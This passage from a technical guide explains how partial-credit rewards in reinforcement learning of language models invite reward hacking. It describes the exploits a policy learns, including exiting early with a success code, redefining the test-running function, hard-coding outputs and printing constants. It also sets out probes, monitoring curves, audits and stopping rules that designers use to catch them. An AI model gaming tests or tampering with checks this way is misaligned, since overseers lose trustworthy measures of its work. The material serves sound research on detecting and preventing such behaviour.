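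Exiting early with a success code, by contrast, passes all the tests at once, so it earns 1 under both rewards. Overwriting the tests can have the same effect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model learned to get the full reward without solving the problem by redefining the function that runs the tests.

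### New exploits and old ones at a different price

Partial credit adds a new exploit when it rewards behaviour that could never earn anything under the binary reward. If the complete version of an exploit already earns the binary reward, partial credit instead changes how much effort it takes to earn reward from that exploit.

| Behaviour | Binary reward | Partial credit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
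| Wrong physics with units, a fraction and a boxed number | 0 | 0.45 in Yang's scheme | New exploit |
| Hard-coding three of ten test outputs | 0 | 0.3 under the pass rate | Old exploit, cheaper |
| Exiting early with a success code | 1 | 1 under the pass rate | No change |
| Giving an answer 8% off when the tolerance is 10% | 1 | 0.2 on a linear curve | Old exploit, less profitable |

Partial credit creates new exploits mostly through reward components that a policy can earn without attempting the task. Rewarding closeness to the true value can also create them, if a blind guess is usually close. These exploits matter most when correct answers are rare, because the easy credit then accounts for nearly all the differences in reward within a group of sampled answers.

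How long the harm lasts depends on whether earning the easy credit conflicts with solving the task. A bonus for units stops mattering once every answer earns it. But if correct derivations are long, a bonus for short solutions keeps pushing the policy away from them as long as it remains in the reward.

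## Testing a partial-credit reward before and during training

A designer can find many exploits before training starts by writing answers that ignore the task, scoring them with the reward code, and comparing the results with the untrained policy's average score.

### Answers that ignore the task

Suppose a coding problem has ten tests, six of which expect the output "NO". A program that always prints "NO" earns 0.6 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary one. If the untrained policy averages 0.4 on this problem, this program usually scores above its group's average when the policy writes it, so training reinforces it until the policy's average passes 0.6.

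This can happen even when the group contains a correct program. In a group with one correct program, one that always prints "NO" and six that earn 0.3 each, the advantages are +2.41, +0.73 and −0.52 respectively.

The designer should try an empty answer, a constant, a random guess, a correctly formatted answer with meaningless content, and the data set's typical value. For free-form numbers, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) uses the most common reference answer as its constant. A smooth reward may favour a different constant, so it is safer to try the median, zero and each reference answer.

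In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 147 environments and corrected 16 that gave high scores to constant or trivial answers. The table shows three of these cases and one from *SecureCodeRL* (2026), whose reward gives credit for each stage a program reaches.

| Task | Answer that ignores it | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a graphics driver | Reject every shader program | About 0.6 | Best honest driver: 0.37 |
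| Write a WebAssembly interpreter | Print "error" every time | 28.74 | Best honest result: about 38 |
| Find the ingredients of a chemical reaction | Return the product itself | 0.67 | Honest wrong answers: 0.37 to 0.59 on average |
| Write a Python program (*SecureCodeRL*) | Print anything | 0.6 | All tests passed: 1 |

An agent can also score well by doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in the benchmark $\tau$-bench, because some requests should be refused and so require no change to the database.

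*Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran but gave wrong output. During training, the partial credit rose faster than the full credit, and some programs just printed a fixed string such as "0". Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without the partial credit.

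A short calculation would have exposed the risk. If honest attempts are correct with probability $a$ and crash with probability $c$, their average reward is $a + 0.2(1-a-c)$. When $c > 4a$, this is less than the 0.2 for printing "0". For example, a policy that is correct on 5% of honest attempts earns more by printing "0" if over 20% of those attempts crash.

### Checking the repair

Rescaling the scores so that the trivial answer earns 0 and a perfect one earns 1 does not repair the reward for GRPO, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages the same. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales scores this way when it reports benchmark results.

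Zarov and colleagues' repairs include Youden's $J$, which for the "NO" problem is

$$J = (\text{share of YES tests passed}) + (\text{share of NO tests passed}) - 1.$$

The constant program gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. A program that crashes gets −1, so the constant program still beats it unless the designer also raises negative values to zero. But then a program that guesses at random averages 0.13 on this suite, because negative scores no longer offset its positive ones.

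Zarov and colleagues found a similar flaw in a reward that multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid inputs. A model that always gave the same verdict received no credit, but one that guessed by coin flip received a quarter of the credit. The designer should therefore rerun all the probes after each repair.

The same test should include known correct solutions, which should receive full marks. *CFAgentBench* (2026) replays correct solutions and runs a do-nothing agent before it tests any model. Slightly altered answers can expose loose checks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generated such answers for a deliberately faulty mathematics verifier, which accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number accepted to 28, and tightening the numerical check cut it to zero.

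These probes find only the exploits that someone thinks to try. Many of the flaws in Zarov and colleagues' environments were first noticed in the model's attempts rather than in a code review.

### Does the better answer get more credit?

A reward can pass the trivial-answer test and still rank real attempts badly. To check for this, the designer collects pairs of wrong answers in which one is known to be better. For example, one answer might come from multiplying with the right method but making a slip, and the other from a blind guess. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the worse answer gets more credit, with ties counting as half. A reward that ranks at random has an expected selection error of 0.5.

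Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could calculate the true quality of every answer. A model had to say which features of a request led an access-control program to allow or block it. One imperfect reward checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. It ranked 21% of pairs wrongly.

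During training, the model learned to exploit that gap by citing seven or eight of the ten features, where three might have been enough. On held-out cases, the imperfect reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A reward with a selection error of only 3% did little or no harm.

However, selection error didn't predict the size of the damage. Training on the imperfect reward instead of the true score lowered performance by about 0.22 in the original experiments, but by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repetitions with other software and settings. Selection error also depends on which pairs of answers the designer chooses, and the policy may later produce kinds of answers that none of those pairs contain.

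### The best of many answers

A designer can find exploits they hadn't imagined by sampling, say, 64 answers per problem from the untrained policy, keeping the one with the most partial credit, and grading it strictly. Repeating this with the best of 4 and the best of 16 shows how the strict grades change as selection for partial credit gets stronger.

Suppose that on the "NO" problem the untrained policy writes a correct program 1% of the time and the constant program 5% of the time, and that all its other programs earn less than 0.6.

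| Programs sampled | Best one is correct | Best one always prints "NO" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 18% |
| 16 | 15% | 48% |
| 64 | 47% | 51% |

The encouraging results in the middle column are not evidence for partial credit, because a binary reward would pick out the correct programs just as often. The designer should set aside the fully correct answers and check whether the best-scoring failures use sounder methods than the average failure, or need smaller repairs. If so, the partial credit is favoring answers that are closer to correct. In this case, nearly all of the best-scoring failures are the same useless program.

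This previews training because both processes shift probability towards answers with high rewards. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution of answers hasn't changed. For the best of $n$ answers it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 3.2 for $n = 64$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that, in the limit, picking the best of $n$ is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on this divergence.

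*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of the preview working. Training a model on its own judgments of school mathematics raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at 20%. The same pattern appeared without training when Zhou selected the best-scoring answers on code and competition mathematics.

Sampling can also show which problems are likely to reward wrong programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per problem from an untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. These counts closely tracked where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

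But sampling can miss rare exploits. If none of 1,000 answers contains an exploit, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, which is common enough to turn up during training. Even a known starting rate doesn't determine when an exploit will take over. In 325 training runs on coding problems, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and chance all affected the timing.

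### Two curves during training

During training, the designer should regularly sample answers to held-out problems and plot their average partial credit alongside the share that are strictly correct. Tracking a proxy against the true measure became standard after Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

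For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. Setting the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula with the same rise and fall. These fits describe learned reward models, so they don't imply that every fixed partial-credit formula has such a peak.

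If both curves rise, training is working, but the policy may still be learning exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real improvement and growing exploitation in the same runs. Rising curves also don't show that partial credit helped, because a binary reward might have raised correctness faster.

Rising partial credit with flat correctness is harder to interpret. The policy may be getting closer to its first correct answers, settling on partly correct ones, or collecting easy credit. Plotting each reward term separately and making a histogram of scores both help. In Zarov and colleagues' WebAssembly task, 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74, the score for always printing "error". On the "NO" problem, the warning sign would be a growing spike at 0.6.

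If credit rises while correctness falls, the policy is earning more reward while getting worse at the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a formula for this with a pass-or-fail reward. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted ones are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward rises by 60%, but correctness falls from 0.45 to 0.40. The reward curve shows only $p$, so detecting the fall requires a separate strict check.

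That check has to avoid sharing the reward's flaws. If both use the same faulty parser, for example, both scores will rise as the policy exploits the parser's errors.

When strict grading takes too many resources to use on every answer, the designer can reserve it for suspicious groups. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) concentrated it on groups where few answers passed the ordinary check, since a rare pass gets the largest advantage. On coding problems, this nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs, while checking groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52%. Giving caught cheats a lower reward than ordinary failures also worked much better than giving them the same reward.

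### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule for cases where the true reward is unknown. They treat the proxy and true rewards as vectors and assume that the angle between them is at most $\theta$. Training stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert.$$

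The change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new policies' frequencies of taking each action in each state, and $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy vector after removing the parts that can't affect how policies rank. Every true reward within the angle must rise while the proxy's slope is above the threshold, but at least one possible true reward would fall once the slope drops below it.

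In small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but because it guards against the worst case, it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It fails if the designer underestimates $\theta$. Language models also have far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the change in behaviour exactly.

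A simpler rule for tasks with checkable answers is to save the policy at intervals and keep the version with the highest strict correctness on held-out problems. The final score should come from a separate set of problems, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. With 200 problems and a true accuracy of 50%, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If 20 saved versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be nearly 7 points too high on average.

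Partial credit may have to improve failed attempts for some time before any succeed, so stopping training as soon as the share of correct answers is flat would defeat the purpose. A designer can instead set a deadline for the first correct answers, and stop sooner if the share falls clearly below an earlier level.

### A fair comparison with the binary reward

The designer still has to find out whether the binary reward would have done as well. Both versions should start from the same policy, use the same problems and get the same amount of tuning. The designer should also compare them twice, once after equal numbers of updates and once after equal compute, counting discarded answers and verification time. DAPO, for example, may discard many more groups under a binary reward and so have to sample more answers per update.

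Comparing two rewards takes more than one training run with each. If the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 1.5$ points, the standard error is 2.1 points for one run with each reward and 0.95 points for five. Five runs with each can therefore distinguish the rewards only if their average scores differ by more than about 2 points, or two standard errors.

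In the Lua experiment, the two models trained with partial credit scored 18.6% and 20.2% on a second benchmark, while the main model trained without it scored 23.0%. But two more ordinary runs from *Agnostics*' tuning experiments scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so the ranges overlap. The evidence that partial credit did harm comes mainly from the other set of problems, where the gap was much larger.

Zhang's study is a good model for the design, although it compared two sets of tests rather than two kinds of credit. Both versions used the same problems, settings, compute and five random seeds, and both were graded on a larger test set. Zhang stated in advance that a difference below 1.5 points would count as negligible. Training with the weaker tests lowered scores by 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Because that bound is below 1.5, the result supports the conclusion that the difference was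 small, not just that none was detected. The result covers small models trained for 400 steps, and no comparison can rule out an exploit that appears only in training longer than its own runs.

If the reward has several terms, the next step is to remove one at a time, a test missing from Yang's physics experiment. Removal can mislead when terms overlap. For example, if bonuses for units and for formatting both reward the same tidy presentation, removing either may change nothing, even though together they do harm. Adding each term separately to the binary reward can reveal the harm. Testing four terms both ways takes ten versions, including the full and binary rewards, or 50 runs with five seeds per version, so a designer may want to screen the terms on a smaller model first.

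Counting the errors that a repair removes cannot replace these runs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs to a verifier removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy.

### Regrading with a stricter check

Regrading saved answers needs no new training. For numerical tasks, the designer can tighten the tolerance, for example from 1% to 0.1%, and see which policy's score drops more. If the score of the policy trained with partial credit drops far more, that policy has learned to get close rather than to be exact. A tighter tolerance can't distinguish a correct derivation from a memorised answer, so changing the numbers in the problems also helps.

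For code, the equivalent is a set of new tests that played no part in training. Policies that have learned to print common outputs should do badly on tests with a different mix of answers. But errors that both sets of tests miss will stay hidden, and the new tests can themselves be wrong. When Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the new tests, only about 48% were verifiably wrong. Someone should read a sample of the disagreements before treating the new tests' results as correct.
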